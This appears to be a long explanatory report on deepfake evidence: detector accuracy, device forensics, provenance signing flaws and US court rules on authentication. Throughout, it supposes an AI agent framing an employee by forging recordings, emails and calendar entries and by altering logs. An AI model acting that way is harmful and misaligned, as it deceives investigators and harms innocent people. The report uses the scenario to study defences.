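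Whether AI was used on a recording and whether the recording is genuine can have different answers. A good mimic can make a false recording without AI, and an investigator may use AI to reduce the noise on a genuine one. Lars Daniel, the forensic examiner, accepts enhancement that clarifies what a camera captured. He would not accept an "unblurred" face as evidence of identity, because the software has guessed the missing detail. Traces of AI in the recording of the safety official would help her a great deal, but somebody would still have to ask what the AI did. Finding no traces would not prove that she said the words.

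### How detectors work

A detector is usually a neural network that learns statistical differences between genuine and fake files from labelled examples. For example, many image generators enlarge a small internal picture to full size, which leaves a regular pattern in the finished image. Cloned speech can have slightly odd pitch or rhythm. Some video detectors score single frames and average the results, while others also measure how the picture changes between frames.

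A detector gives each file a score, and the user treats any file above some threshold as fake. A lower threshold catches more fakes but also flags more genuine files. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers often report the AUC (area under the curve). This is the chance that a randomly chosen fake scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine file, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin. Audio researchers tend to prefer the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes missed equals the share of genuine files wrongly flagged, with 50 percent being no better than guessing.

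The main weakness of detection software is that each way of making a fake leaves different traces. Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues (2026) explain in *VendorBench-100* that a detector that does well on face swaps may fail on pictures generated entirely by AI, and that new generators cause the same problem. Developers therefore have to keep collecting new fakes and retraining their detectors. Daniel rejects the alternative of cataloguing known fakes, as investigators do with images of child abuse. Cataloguing works for those images because people share the same one thousands of times, whereas an AI can make a new fake for every victim.

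### Results outside the laboratory

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had suspected of being fake in 2024. Much of the material came from users of TrueMedia.org, a free checking service for journalists and later the public, and the rest came from flagged social media posts. Open-source detectors that had been close to perfect on academic test sets did little better than chance on this material. Their AUC, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, fell by an average of 50 percent for video, 48 percent for audio and 45 percent for images. One audio detector fell from 1.00 to 0.43.

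Commercial detectors did better. The best ones were right 78 percent of the time on video, 89 percent on audio and 82 percent on images. The audio figure is probably too high, because commercial detectors helped determine some of the labels used to score them. When the researchers couldn't trace a clip's origin, they labelled it fake only if it had audible signs of fakery and at least two commercial detectors classified it as fake.

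Chandra and colleagues estimate that human analysts are at least 90 percent accurate, since two analysts labelling the same item disagreed less than 10 percent of the time. The estimate is shaky because two people can agree and both be wrong, and the team left out items it could not decide. The analysts also had an advantage over the software, which had only the file. They could search for the full-length original or read what fact-checkers had written, so part of their success came from tracing origins, not spotting artefacts.

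Accuracy fell by 31 percent on videos in which only some of the faces were fake. Audio detectors did worse with background noise, even after the researchers had retrained them on part of the collection. The outside experts in the Pikesville case recognised the fake despite the added noise, but they were specialists with weeks to work on a criminal case.

Video generators have improved since 2024. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) used seven recent generators to make 2,420 short clips of people speaking in public, and compared them with 271 real clips. Nine detectors had AUCs between 0.44 and 0.70 (0.5 is chance), against 0.76 to 0.94 on an older collection. One scored 0.35 on clips from commercial generators, which means it usually rated the fake as more genuine than the real clip. But all nine had been trained on a single collection of manipulated faces published in 2019,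 and the researchers tested no commercial detectors. The results are therefore better evidence of how quickly training goes out of date than of how well the best detector a police force could buy today would perform.

Published results for audio deepfake detectors range from nearly perfect to no better than chance. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026), which promotes a commercial detector, reports 99.93 percent accuracy on a private test, with three errors in 4,524 files. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), a companion paper, cites much worse results for academic detectors on harder material. Eleven of them had equal error rates of 40 to 50 percent on social media fakes in 14 languages. Others had rates of 38 to 56 percent when researchers played speech through a loudspeaker and recorded it again. Genuine evidence can be re-recorded this way too, for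 instance when someone holds a phone up to an answering machine. The poor results come from different detectors, so they don't refute the 99.93 percent figure, but that figure doesn't show how well the commercial product would handle a re-recorded voicemail.

A single detector's accuracy can vary a lot between voice generators. The detector in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026) was right 94.5 percent of the time overall, but only about 84 percent on two families of generator. One of those families dominates free, downloadable voice software.

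Deshmukh and colleagues tested 36 image detectors on 100 pictures chosen to be difficult. Commercial services typically did best, followed by general-purpose AI models, while most open-source detectors trailed. A hundred pictures are too few to rank products reliably, but the test shows how advertised accuracy can mislead. Because 79 of the pictures were fake, a program that answered "fake" every time would be 79 percent accurate but useless. Several detectors separated real from fake quite well but came with a badly chosen threshold for calling a picture fake, so a customer who accepted their verdicts would get poor results.

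Software has much less to measure in a forged letter or invoice. Programs can use a text's structure and the predictability of its wording to estimate whether AI wrote it. That estimate is little help in a forgery case, because honest people also use AI to write letters and a forger can write one without it. It is more useful to look for facts that don't fit, such as the typeface in the Turkish coup documents or an account number that the bank never issued.

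A manager with no forensic budget may ask a chatbot whether a video is fake. Chomnalez and Marchl (2026), in *AI Fools Itself*, describe a NewsGuard test of whether three chatbots could recognise videos made with OpenAI's generator Sora. According to the excerpt that the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules reprinted, the testers used a free tool to remove Sora's visible watermark from 20 videos. Grok failed to identify the videos as AI-generated 95 percent of the time, ChatGPT 92.5 percent and Gemini 78 percent. With the watermark in place, Gemini made no mistakes and ChatGPT failed 7.5 percent of the time, so the chatbots seem to have relied largely on the watermark. The test is small and dates from January 2026, and newer models may do better, but a manager who had asked ChatGPT about an unmarked video that month would probably have been falsely reassured.

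### What a positive result is worth

Suppose an organisation checks 1,000 items of evidence, of which 10 are fake. Its detector correctly classifies 90 percent of fakes and 90 percent of genuine items.

| | Flagged as fake | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Genuine | 99 | 891 | 990 |
| Total | 108 | 892 | 1,000 |

The detector flags 108 items, but only 9 of them (about 8 percent) are fake, even though it is "90 percent accurate". Genuine items outnumber fakes by 99 to 1, so a small error rate among them produces more flags than the fakes do.

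How often a detector's flags are right depends on the share of fakes among the recordings it tests. Among recordings that the accused person has specifically denied, perhaps half are fake. In 1,000 such recordings, a detector that correctly classifies 90 percent of both fake and genuine recordings would flag 450 of the 500 fakes and 50 of the 500 genuine ones, so 90 percent of its flags would be right. Nobody knows the real share of fakes among disputed recordings, and an expert who reports only the detector's accuracy has left out a figure needed to judge how likely a flagged recording is to be fake.

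The kind of mistake a detector makes also matters. The best commercial image detector in *Deepfake-Eval-2024* caught only 71 percent of the fakes, but the published figures imply that it wrongly flagged only about 1 percent of the genuine images. Among the same 1,000 items, it would catch about 7 fakes and wrongly flag about 10 genuine items, so around 40 percent of its flags would be right. That is far better than 8 percent for screening a large archive. The detector would suit the official less well, because it would miss nearly three in ten fakes, and her employer might take a missed fake as proof that the recording is real.

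Detectors often express their results in a way that hides all this. The Legal Intelligencer article gives the example of a tool that reports an "86% likelihood" that a video is fake. The tool can't calculate that likelihood without an estimate of how common fakes are among the videos people give it. The article also criticises such tools for ignoring other explanations, such as compression or uneven lighting. Examiners of browsing histories normally set out such explanations.

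### A forger who chooses the fake

Researchers measure a detector's average accuracy by testing it on many kinds of fakes, good and bad, and counting how many it catches. That average applies to real cases only if the fakes arrive more or less at random. But a person or an AI agent trying to frame someone can choose which fake to submit, and needs only one to get through.

A detector may offer almost no protection if the forger can use it too. A detector that catches 90 percent of fakes misses one in ten, and an AI agent could easily make ten versions of a recording. A forger who tests fakes first will submit one that the detector misses. If forgers do this, the detector will catch hardly any of the fakes submitted as evidence, although its benchmark score hasn't changed.

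A forger may not need access to a detector, because researchers publish detectors' weaknesses so that others can fix them. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) cites one benchmark in which simple changes to file quality defeated most open-source detectors.

Officials have one advantage, which is that the forger can't change a file after sending it, while detectors keep improving. An examiner can test the file with a product the forger never tried, or test it again a year later with one trained on newer fakes. Organisations can help by using more than one detector and not disclosing which ones. But later tests can't prevent a suspension imposed on the day the file arrives.

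### Examining the source device

Because software that judges the file alone is so unreliable, Daniel prefers to examine the phone or computer it came from. In the article excerpted by the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, he calls this the only method that consistently gives a reliable basis for saying that a seriously disputed image or video is genuine. He earns his living from such examinations, but his argument for them is good. Even if a forger perfects one file, it still has to agree with thousands of other files and records on the phone.

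When a phone receives a threatening text message, the messaging app normally keeps it in a database with the sender's number or account and the time it arrived. The phone may also have stored the on-screen notification, and any backup made since should contain a copy. An examiner compares these records. Someone who inserted a false message into the database would also have to change the notification and the backup, and make the new entry fit the order of the messages around it.

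Some of these copies last longer than the owner expects. MacRumors' *iOS 26.4.2 Patches Flaw That Let FBI Extract Deleted Signal Messages* describes how the FBI recovered message previews from an iPhone's notification database, although the defendant had deleted the Signal app and set his messages to disappear. Apple has since changed how the phone handles these previews, so examiners can't assume that a newer phone would have kept a copy, and a missing notification is weaker evidence than it used to be.

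Photographs have a similar context. A camera usually numbers its pictures in order, and a phone may record where each one was taken. If a picture supposedly taken in March has a number that falls between those of two pictures from June, its date is suspect. Sometimes a single file is enough to expose a forgery. In the Californian housing dispute, the metadata of one deepfaked video listed the camera as an iPhone 6, but the plaintiffs' story required a feature that only an iPhone 15 or newer has. People can edit metadata, so finding a contradiction in it is much stronger evidence than finding none.

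Most of these checks fail on a screenshot because it is only a new picture of what was on the screen. Its timestamp shows when someone took the screenshot, not when anyone sent the message. It contains no database entry and no record of the phone number behind the displayed name. An examiner can look for mismatched fonts or spacing, but a careful forgery won't have any. The examiner needs the phone, and in the Sims case nobody could produce the original message. A screenshot deserves very little weight if its owner can't or won't hand over the phone, although honest people do lose and replace their phones.

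The method has limits even when the phone is available. If someone photographs a monitor displaying an AI-generated image, the phone will record a new photograph with a true time and place. Daniel says an experienced examiner can often, but not always, spot traces of this. If the recording of the official came from an anonymous email account, there may be no device to examine. The lack of a device ought to count in her favour, though a genuine whistleblower might also want to stay anonymous.

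### When the examiner's own software is faulty

Police usually examine a phone by connecting it to an extraction tool, which copies the data and organises it into a report. The Israeli company Cellebrite is a popular supplier of these tools. Its UFED program copies the data, and a second program, Physical Analyzer, makes it searchable.

In April 2021 Moxie Marlinspike, who created Signal, reported serious flaws in both Cellebrite programs (*Exploiting vulnerabilities in Cellebrite UFED and Physical Analyzer from an app's perspective*, moxie0, 2021). An extraction tool has to read files from many different apps, and any of those files could be malicious. Marlinspike found that a specially prepared file in any app on the phone could run any code its maker chose on the examiner's computer. That code could add or remove messages and photographs in the report on that phone, and in earlier and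 later reports on other people's phones, without altering timestamps or causing checksums to fail (checksums work much like hash values). One component of the software dated from 2012 and lacked more than a hundred security updates.

Cellebrite responded quickly, but it is less clear how much it fixed. The company wrote in *Our Mission Remains Clear* that it had issued "a minor update" within hours and that its results were forensically sound. Motherboard's *Cellebrite Pushes Update After Signal Owner Hacks Device* quotes a notice telling customers that new versions of both programs addressed "a recently identified security vulnerability". According to the notice, one method of extracting iPhone data was also now limited to UFED. Pfefferkorn (2021) reports in *I Have a Lot to Say About Signal’s Cellebrite Hack* that one customer thought this reduced the exposure but did not really fix the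 problem.

Cellebrite said it had found no case of anyone exploiting the flaw, though Pfefferkorn points out that it did not explain how it knew. Although she had done some consulting for Signal, she thought the discovery would overturn few convictions, if any. Judges want evidence that someone altered the data in the case before them, not just that someone could have. Police can also answer a specific doubt by extracting the phone's data again with another company's tool. If both tools find a disputed message, the first report was probably sound. This works only while the phone is still in its original state, so the defence has good reason to ask the police to preserve it.

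An AI agent would find it difficult to frame someone this way. It would need an unpatched flaw, a way to get a file onto a phone that police later seize, and some idea of which tool the police would use. The episode matters more as a warning that a neat forensic report is also the output of software, which an opponent may need to examine.

### What a signed photograph proves

Provenance data is meant to show where a file came from before any dispute begins. Content Credentials, based on the C2PA standard, work roughly as follows. The camera holds a secret digital key. When it takes a picture, it calculates a hash of the image and uses the key to sign the hash together with details such as the time and the camera model. A certificate from the manufacturer links the key to a real camera. Anyone can then check the signature, and the check fails if someone has changed the picture.

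A valid signature shows that a particular key signed this exact file. It doesn't show that the scene was real, since a camera will also sign a photograph of a staged fight or of an image displayed on a monitor. Nor does it show that the camera took the picture, unless the manufacturer has made sure that the camera signs only pictures it took.

Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6III camera with an update on 27 August 2025 and confirmed a fault in it on 4 September, according to the company email in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice*. A user named Adam Horshack had found that the camera's multiple-exposure function, which blends pictures together, would accept a picture from another camera and sign the result. heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* stresses that he did not have to break the cryptography. He later obtained a valid signature for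 an AI-generated image of a pug flying an aeroplane.

The false signatures were harder to withdraw than to make. Nikon suspended the service, but PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) explains that this only stopped new users from installing certificates. Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reports that the company then revoked every certificate it had issued, but some independent checking sites still accepted the falsified pictures, according to heise online's *Photo news*. Revoking a certificate protects people only if the site they use checks for revocations. Photographers who had signed genuine pictures with the Z6III in those first days also lost their proof of authenticity.

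Few files have a signature. Leica, Sony and Canon have also joined C2PA or related efforts, but Daniel says the vast majority of photographs offered as evidence carry no provenance data, so a missing signature is no reason to suspect a picture. Makers of AI generators can label their output as well, and some embed marks that people can't see. Gemini recognised all five test images from Google's own generator after NewsGuard had removed the visible marks. But Deshmukh and colleagues point out that labelling is voluntary, and a forger can choose a generator that doesn't label its output.

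Provenance data would help the official most if her company already distrusted unsigned recordings. But almost all genuine recordings are currently unsigned, so the company would have to ignore those too, and few companies would agree to that.

### Records that other people hold

Anyone checking a recording can also look for other evidence that would exist if the event had happened. If the official offered secrets to a competitor by phone, her phone company should have a record of a call between the two numbers at that time. If they met in another city, her bank records may show what she bought that day and where. The phone and calendar of the competitor's employee may also hold evidence. A guide for judges from the National Center for State Courts and the Thomson Reuters Institute recommends looking for this kind of corroboration and asking who has had access to the evidence.

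Phone company records helped Melissa Sims, and bank records helped Angela Lipps, without anyone having to decide whether an image or a message looked fake.

A framer who expects these checks has to falsify several systems and make them agree. Suppose the chance of altering any one record undetected is one in ten. If three records are independent, the chance of altering all three undetected is one in a thousand. Each extra record is also another place where the framer can get a time or a number wrong, and breaking into a bank's systems is far riskier than cloning a voice.

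If one AI agent could change the official's email, calendar and door-badge log, an investigator should not treat them as three independent records and should give more weight to records outside the employer's control. Even those can mislead if the agent has built its story around a trip the official really made, because her bank records would show that she travelled but not whether the alleged conversation took place.

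Outside records also leave gaps. A phone company can usually show which numbers were in contact and when, but not what anyone said. A call through an internet app may not appear in its call log at all. A gap is much weaker evidence than a contradiction. If the official supposedly met the competitor in Chicago, the lack of any payment there could mean that someone else paid.

The official can collect some of this herself on the first day by downloading her bank statements and phone bill. Getting the competitor's records or the login history of the anonymous email account usually takes a police request or a court order. Companies routinely delete old logs, so somebody has to ask for them early, possibly before any expert has said whether the recording is fake.

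## Would a court admit a fabricated item?

If the case against the safety official reaches trial, the prosecutor has to authenticate the recording before the jury hears it, which is easy to do in American courts. Judges in several states have recently had to decide what to do when someone calls a recording a deepfake, and they have disagreed.

### What Rule 901 requires

Rule 901(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the party offering an item to produce enough evidence to support a finding that the item is what the party says it is. In *Huddleston v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court explained that under this kind of standard the judge decides only whether a jury could reasonably find the fact more likely true than not. The judge therefore doesn't decide whether the item is genuine.

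If a judge thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the voice on the recording is the official's, but a reasonable juror could hear the same evidence and put the chance above 50 percent, the judge should admit the recording and let the lawyers argue about it in front of the jury. In the *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026), Jesse Furman, the federal judge who chairs the committee, calls this a low standard. On most other preliminary questions, such as whether an expert's method is reliable, the judge must be personally persuaded by a preponderance of the evidence.

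The low standard saves time, since in most cases nobody seriously doubts a photograph or a letter, and it leaves real factual disputes to the jury. Rule 901(b) lists examples of sufficient proof. A witness who knows about the item can say what it is, and anyone familiar with a person's voice can identify it on a recording, even if they weren't present at the conversation.

A sincere witness can therefore authenticate a fake. Suppose the prosecutor calls the official's deputy, who has worked with her for six years. He listens to the recording and swears, honestly but wrongly, that it is her voice. On cross-examination he will admit that he wasn't there and doesn't know who made the recording, but he will probably stand by his opinion, because the software built the voice from hers.

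In *Burnley v. Valentin* (2026), a dispute over a settlement agreement in a Virginia federal court, the plaintiff offered a recording of a phone call, and the defendant said it was a deepfake. After a hearing, the court ruled that the plaintiff had authenticated the recording through testimony from a person who knew the defendant's voice. No court has found that the recording was fake. But Daniel Capra, who summarised the case for the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules as its reporter, objects to the court's reasoning because deepfakes can fool the very people who know the voice.

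The other rules of evidence would not help the official much. The hearsay rule keeps out many statements made outside court, but not a defendant's own words when the prosecutor offers them against her. A judge can exclude evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as proof. But a recording of the official offering to sell secrets would be very strong proof if it were real, so a judge who thinks a jury could find it genuine probably won't exclude it on that ground.

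Authentication protects the official even less against planted files. Since 2017, Rule 902(14) has allowed a qualified person to authenticate a copy of a drive with a written certificate, usually after comparing hash values. If the prosecutor claims only that the files were on her laptop when police seized it, the claim is true and the judge will admit them. The jury then has to decide who put them there.

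### When a party calls a recording a deepfake

New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, was much stricter in February 2026. In *Matter of M.S.*, a family court case involving videos that appeared to show an adult having sex with a child, it held by four votes to three that the videos had not met the authentication requirement. The majority noted that someone who had custody of the videos at one point had technical skills. It also gave little weight to the furniture and other details matching the real room, because most fabricated videos start from real pictures of real places.

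The majority was right to give the furniture little weight. An AI agent with access to the company's video meetings could copy the official's office down to the plant on the windowsill, so a colleague's recognising the office would be almost no evidence that the item is genuine.

The dissenting judges thought the majority had made it too easy to keep genuine evidence out. Judge Singas wrote that the ruling rested on "sheer surmise" that a person with some technical ability might have made a deepfake. She feared that any litigant who merely alleged a deepfake would now force the other side to hire a video expert. Judge Troutman asked how anyone could authenticate a video if circumstantial evidence no longer counted. Singas also cited Maryland's highest court, which held in *Mooney v. State* (2024) that the party offering an item does not have to rule out every possibility that it is false.

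The majority may not have meant to go as far as the dissenters feared, since it had identified a person with the skill and opportunity to fake the videos. But nobody established that the videos were fake. If they were real, the ruling kept evidence of a child's abuse out of the case. A strict rule protects people who have been framed, but it also hurts genuine victims who have a recording and no expert to authenticate it.

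The Iowa Court of Appeals took the opposite approach in *State v. Amyda* (2026), the sexual abuse case in which the defendant claimed throughout his trial that a video might be a deepfake. The prosecution had authenticated the video with circumstantial evidence, and the court held that "bare conjecture" was not enough to exclude it. The court left the deepfake claim to the jury. The ruling seems right on the evidence in that case, but an innocent defendant who knows only that she never did what the video shows might have nothing more to offer than Amyda did.

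Judge Victoria Kolakowski caught deepfakes in *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield* (2025), the Californian housing dispute. She noticed that a witness in one video spoke in a monotone, did not pause where a speaker normally would and repeated her expressions every few seconds. Her mouth movements did not match the words. Kolakowski compared the video with a genuine one of the same witness and concluded that they showed different people. Some still pictures showed a man in colour against a black-and-white background from a doorbell camera.

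She punished the plaintiffs by dismissing their case. She still suspected their other exhibits, but wrote that the court lacked the "time, funding, or technical expertise" to test them. Capra called the deepfake she caught one of the worst ever. The case shows that a judge can recognise a crude fake when there is a genuine video to compare it with, but that comparison would not expose a well-made clone of the official's voice.

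### The cost of testing a claim

In *DeMissie v. Ford* (2026), a man suing a Las Vegas casino after a scuffle with its security staff claimed that someone had inserted words he never said into the footage. He pointed to a 2.44-second jolt in the casino's surveillance video. The police submitted a sworn statement from the administrator of their body-camera system, and the casino's owner submitted a report from a forensic analyst. The plaintiff did not rebut either, and the federal judge, who watched the footage and saw no sign of alteration, rejected his claim.

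The judge was probably right, but an official who was telling the truth might also have to rely on her own memory of what she had said against the other side's expert.

A defendant may also have trouble getting the material an expert would need. In *United States v. Martinez* (2026), a defendant in California said that some of the government's wiretap recordings were fraudulent, altered or made with AI, and he asked to inspect the original recording equipment. The court refused, reasoning that the government would be able to authenticate the recordings and that he could put his arguments to the jury. Without inspecting the equipment, a defendant who really had been framed might never find the evidence needed to justify the inspection.

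A challenge can also fail because of timing. In a New York lawsuit between a law firm and a man named Cyrulnik, one side submitted an expert report supporting its claim about a suspect video too late, so the court's order gives little indication of how the challenge would have fared on its merits.

### How draft Rule 901(c) would work

The committee has been considering a rule on deepfakes since 2023. Its draft Rule 901(c) would add two steps to the existing test.

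First, the opponent would have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that generative AI had fabricated the item, in whole or in part. The proponent has to meet the same low standard today. If the opponent fails, the judge applies the ordinary rule and doesn't look into the deepfake claim any further.

Second, if the opponent succeeds, the proponent would have to persuade the judge that the item is more likely than not authentic. According to the committee's explanatory note, a witness who recognises the voice will not ordinarily be enough for this. Capra told the committee that the draft would change the results in both *Burnley* and *M.S.* The Virginia plaintiff would have needed better proof than a familiar voice, and the party objecting to the New York videos would have had to present some evidence of fabrication first.

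The opponent would also have to warn the other parties before trial, early enough for them to respond, unless the judge excused the opponent from doing so. The draft covers text as well as pictures and sound, so it would apply to a letter forged by an AI agent.

If the official were a defendant with no expert, she could swear at the first step that the conversation never took place. The draft doesn't settle whether this would be enough. At the committee's meeting in May 2026, according to the minutes attached to Furman's report, Furman suggested that a defendant might fairly easily meet the standard with a sworn statement that he was not the person in a video. Capra replied that the judge would still have to find the statement sufficient and that a simple claim of "deepfake" would not be enough.

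If the defendant testified at this stage, Rule 104(d) would protect her from cross-examination about the rest of the case. She would still reveal part of her defence early, which defendants usually try to avoid.

She would do better to combine her denial with facts that anyone can understand without an expert. The recording came from an anonymous account, and nobody can produce the source device. Her phone company has no record of the call. She was giving a presentation at the time. She may need a court order to get some of the records.

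Most federal judges seem willing to consider a claim that an item is a deepfake without expert evidence. The Federal Judicial Center surveyed federal judges for the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, and asked 679 who had never faced such a claim what support they would require for one. About 42 percent would accept minimal evidence, such as a sworn statement, and another 35 percent would accept a reasoned argument. Only 22 judges, or 3 percent, would insist on expert evidence. These answers were hypothetical, though. Of the eight judges who said they had actually required someone to support such a claim, two had wanted an expert.

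Elizabeth Shapiro, who represents the Justice Department on the committee, asked how an opponent could ever meet the first requirement if the best deepfakes are undetectable. Capra accepted that this would be difficult, but he thought an opponent could point to other signs, such as which device the item came from and whether it was found among genuine items. Access to the source device would therefore be very important.

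If the official met the first requirement, the prosecutor could no longer rely on the deputy who knows her voice and would need something like the source device, a matching phone record or an examiner's report. The judge who thought there was a 40 percent chance that the recording was genuine would now have to exclude it.

The draft would not stop every good fake. If the AI agent had also forged a calendar entry and an email that matched the recording, the judge might raise her estimate to 60 percent and admit the recording. Judges are no better than jurors at hearing whether a recording is fake, but they see more of these disputes, and when deciding whether to admit evidence they can consider material that the rules would keep from a jury, such as an expert's written report. Even if the judge admitted the recording, the official could still present evidence to the jury that it was fake.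 Furman compared this to a confession that a defendant says the police coerced.

A more serious limitation is that the draft covers only items made with generative AI. It would not apply to genuine company files planted on the official's laptop, or to a recording made by a human mimic. The official might know that she never said the words but have no idea how someone made the recording.

Judge James Dever, who chairs the committee that reviews this committee's proposals, asked why the rule should treat AI fakes differently from other forgeries. Capra answered that deepfakes are easier to make and harder to detect, and that a broader rule would disturb settled law on evidence from social media. A broader rule would be safer for a framed defendant, because she would have to show only that the item was false, not that AI had made it.

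The committee is also working on a draft Rule 707 for output that everyone acknowledges came from AI, such as a facial recognition match presented by an employee who only ran the software. The party offering the output would have to show that the system is reliable, as it must for an expert witness's methods. Rule 901(c) instead covers items that someone passes off as genuine.

### The guilty defendant's deepfake defence

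Judges also have to deal with guilty defendants who call genuine recordings fake, a problem known as the liar's dividend. Capra wrote in 2024 that a claim such as "it might be a deepfake" should be "a nonevent" in court. The draft rule's first requirement reflects this view.

Courts can already restrict unsupported claims that evidence is fake without a new rule. The draft rule's explanatory note cites two cases. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), a defendant wanted to show jurors how easy it is to fake a text message. The appeal court agreed that the trial judge could exclude the demonstration because nothing connected it to the messages in that case. In *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), a defence lawyer told the jury, without any basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured". The federal court set aside the judgment for the defence.

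Judges do not apply these limits consistently. Amyda made his unsupported argument throughout his trial, and the court in *Martinez* told the defendant he could present his own to the jury. Capra criticised that result because he wants judges to stop bare claims of manipulation before jurors hear them.

The limits would affect the official too. Under *Peterson*, her lawyer could not clone a voice in the courtroom just to show how easy it is. He would first have to connect the demonstration to her case, perhaps by proving that the company's AI agent had access to hours of her recorded meetings. The requirement is sensible, because otherwise every defendant could make the same demonstration. But a careful forger would try to hide any such connection, and an innocent defendant might not find it before trial.

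Judge Erica Yew of California worries that deepfakes will change the burden of proof in practice. A defendant who appears to commit the crime in a video may feel she has to prove the video is false. Legally, the prosecution still has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt after the judge admits the video, so she can win if the jury merely doubts that it is real. But jurors may not keep that doubt after hearing what sounds like her voice.

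### What the survey of judges counted

The Federal Judicial Center sent its survey to federal trial and bankruptcy judges in January 2026, and 931 of them, or 45 percent, responded. Of the 15 judges who had encountered a deepfake challenge in 2024 and 2025, ten had seen one, one had seen two, and four had seen three or four. That adds up to 24 to 28 challenges, mostly in civil cases.

Because the survey counted objections, it would miss a deepfake that nobody noticed but include a genuine video that a guilty defendant called fake.

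The survey also left out state courts, which handle most American criminal trials and nearly all family cases. *M.S.*, *Amyda* and *Mendones* were all state cases. Yew told NBC News that she knew of no central place for courts to report fabricated evidence, and that she believed it was much more common than the public reports suggest. This is a judge's impression rather than a count, but the survey's results aren't enough to refute it.

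Among the judges who had never faced a deepfake challenge, 55 percent wanted to amend the rules on authenticity, compared with 5 of the 15 who had faced one. The second group is so small that the difference could easily be due to chance, but the result does not support the idea that judges who face the problem find the existing rules unworkable.

### The dispute over a new rule

Capra has become more supportive of a rule on deepfakes. He used to say that Rule 901(c) would rarely be needed, because he had found no reported cases about deepfakes. By April 2026 he had found several, and he argued that existing law has a gap. He wrote that once an opponent has produced actual evidence that an item is a deepfake, the proponent should have to do more than meet the usual low standard for authenticating it. He also thinks judges will learn to recognise deepfakes better than jurors can, because jurors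 usually see only one case.

Paul Grimm, a former federal judge, and Maura Grossman, a lawyer and computer scientist, were early advocates of a new rule. Their version would also require the opponent to make an initial showing that AI had fabricated or altered the item. The proponent would then have to show that the item's value as proof outweighed its prejudicial effect on the opponent. The committee's draft uses a simpler test, whether the item is authentic. This test seems better suited to cases where someone is being framed, because a fake has no value as proof, and a judge can't weigh an item's value without first deciding whether it is real.

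Rebecca Delfino, a law professor in Los Angeles, persuaded the committee to write "generative artificial intelligence" in the draft instead of "artificial intelligence". She argued that the broader term would invite challenges to genuine security footage that someone had merely sharpened with AI. In a 2023 article she had gone further than the committee, proposing that the judge alone should decide whether audiovisual evidence is authentic and that jurors should have to accept the decision. That would keep more fakes from jurors, but an innocent defendant who failed to convince the judge that an item was fake could not then make that argument to the jury.

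Ed Cheng, the law professor who expects people to stop trusting video just because it is video, thinks the existing rules are good enough. He compares deepfakes to eyewitness identifications, which are less reliable than most people believe. Courts have no special authentication rule for eyewitnesses and rely instead on cross-examination, expert evidence and, occasionally, a warning to the jury. Capra calls Cheng's position nihilistic because, in his view, it would have courts give up and let lawyers routinely dismiss genuine evidence as fake. He also objects that a general level of trust in video would apply equally to real and fake videos, so it wouldn't help tell them apart.

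Cheng's comparison also works less well for a framed defendant. A lawyer can look for weaknesses in an eyewitness's account by asking about the lighting, the distance and how long she saw the attacker. The deputy who recognises the official's voice has no such weaknesses to expose, and nobody can cross-examine the recording.

The Justice Department also opposes adopting the draft now. Shapiro said that courts have dealt with edited photographs for years, and that the rule might encourage more deepfake claims, delay trials and force the government to hire experts routinely. The federal public defender on the committee wanted to publish the draft for comment because he expects the problem to reach federal courts. Melissa Sims, the nurse whom police arrested over a text message she says she never sent, also asked the committee for a rule. The Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted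 people, did too, warning that someone could alter surveillance footage to put an innocent suspect at a crime scene, much as corrupt officers have planted drugs.

Some committee members doubted that a rule was necessary, since offering a deepfake in court is already a crime. The threat of prosecution may deter a litigant who knows the item is false, but not a prosecutor who believes it is real. If an AI agent deceived the company and the company deceived the police, nobody in the courtroom would be committing a crime by playing the recording.

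The committee has repeatedly chosen to wait on a deepfake rule. In an earlier report, described in Law360's *Courts' 'Wait And See' On Deepfake Rule Gets Mixed Reviews*, it said that federal courts had handled forgeries adequately for years, and that they already expected some proof from a litigant who alleged that someone had hacked a social media account. In 2025 the committee decided to keep a draft ready without publishing it, according to UIC Law Library's *A Deepfake Evidentiary Rule (Just in Case)*. It took the same position in May 2026, citing the small number of cases and the 15 judges in the survey, and planned to consult experts in the autumn.

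The experts met the committee in Boston on 15 October 2026. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* says the purpose was to find out whether Rules 707 and 901(c) are necessary and, if so, how to write them. According to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026), representatives of OpenAI and Meta expressed concern about how courts would authenticate audio and video. The law firm thought the committee seemed split, possibly because so few judges had reported a challenge. In early November, Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) said that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules, but no formal decision is known.

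Even if the committee changed its mind soon, the new rule would not take effect for years. Capra had calculated that if the committee approved the draft for public comment in May 2026, it could take effect in December 2028 at the earliest, and the delay has probably pushed that date back by at least a year. Until then, a federal judge will apply the existing Rule 901(a) in deciding whether to admit the official's recording.

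### Louisiana and England

States can act sooner. In 2025 Louisiana amended its Code of Civil Procedure to require lawyers to use reasonable diligence to verify that evidence is authentic before offering it. A lawyer who knew or should have known that evidence was false or artificially manipulated violates the rule by offering it without disclosing that fact.

This duty requires a lawyer, who can ask for the source device, to check the item before the judge sees it. It would probably catch a screenshot whose origin nobody can explain. But a lawyer who makes reasonable checks and still believes a good fake has obeyed the law, and the duty doesn't bind people who come to court without a lawyer. The wife in Judge Schlegel's hypothetical could still take a cloned threat to a Louisiana courthouse and ask for a restraining order.

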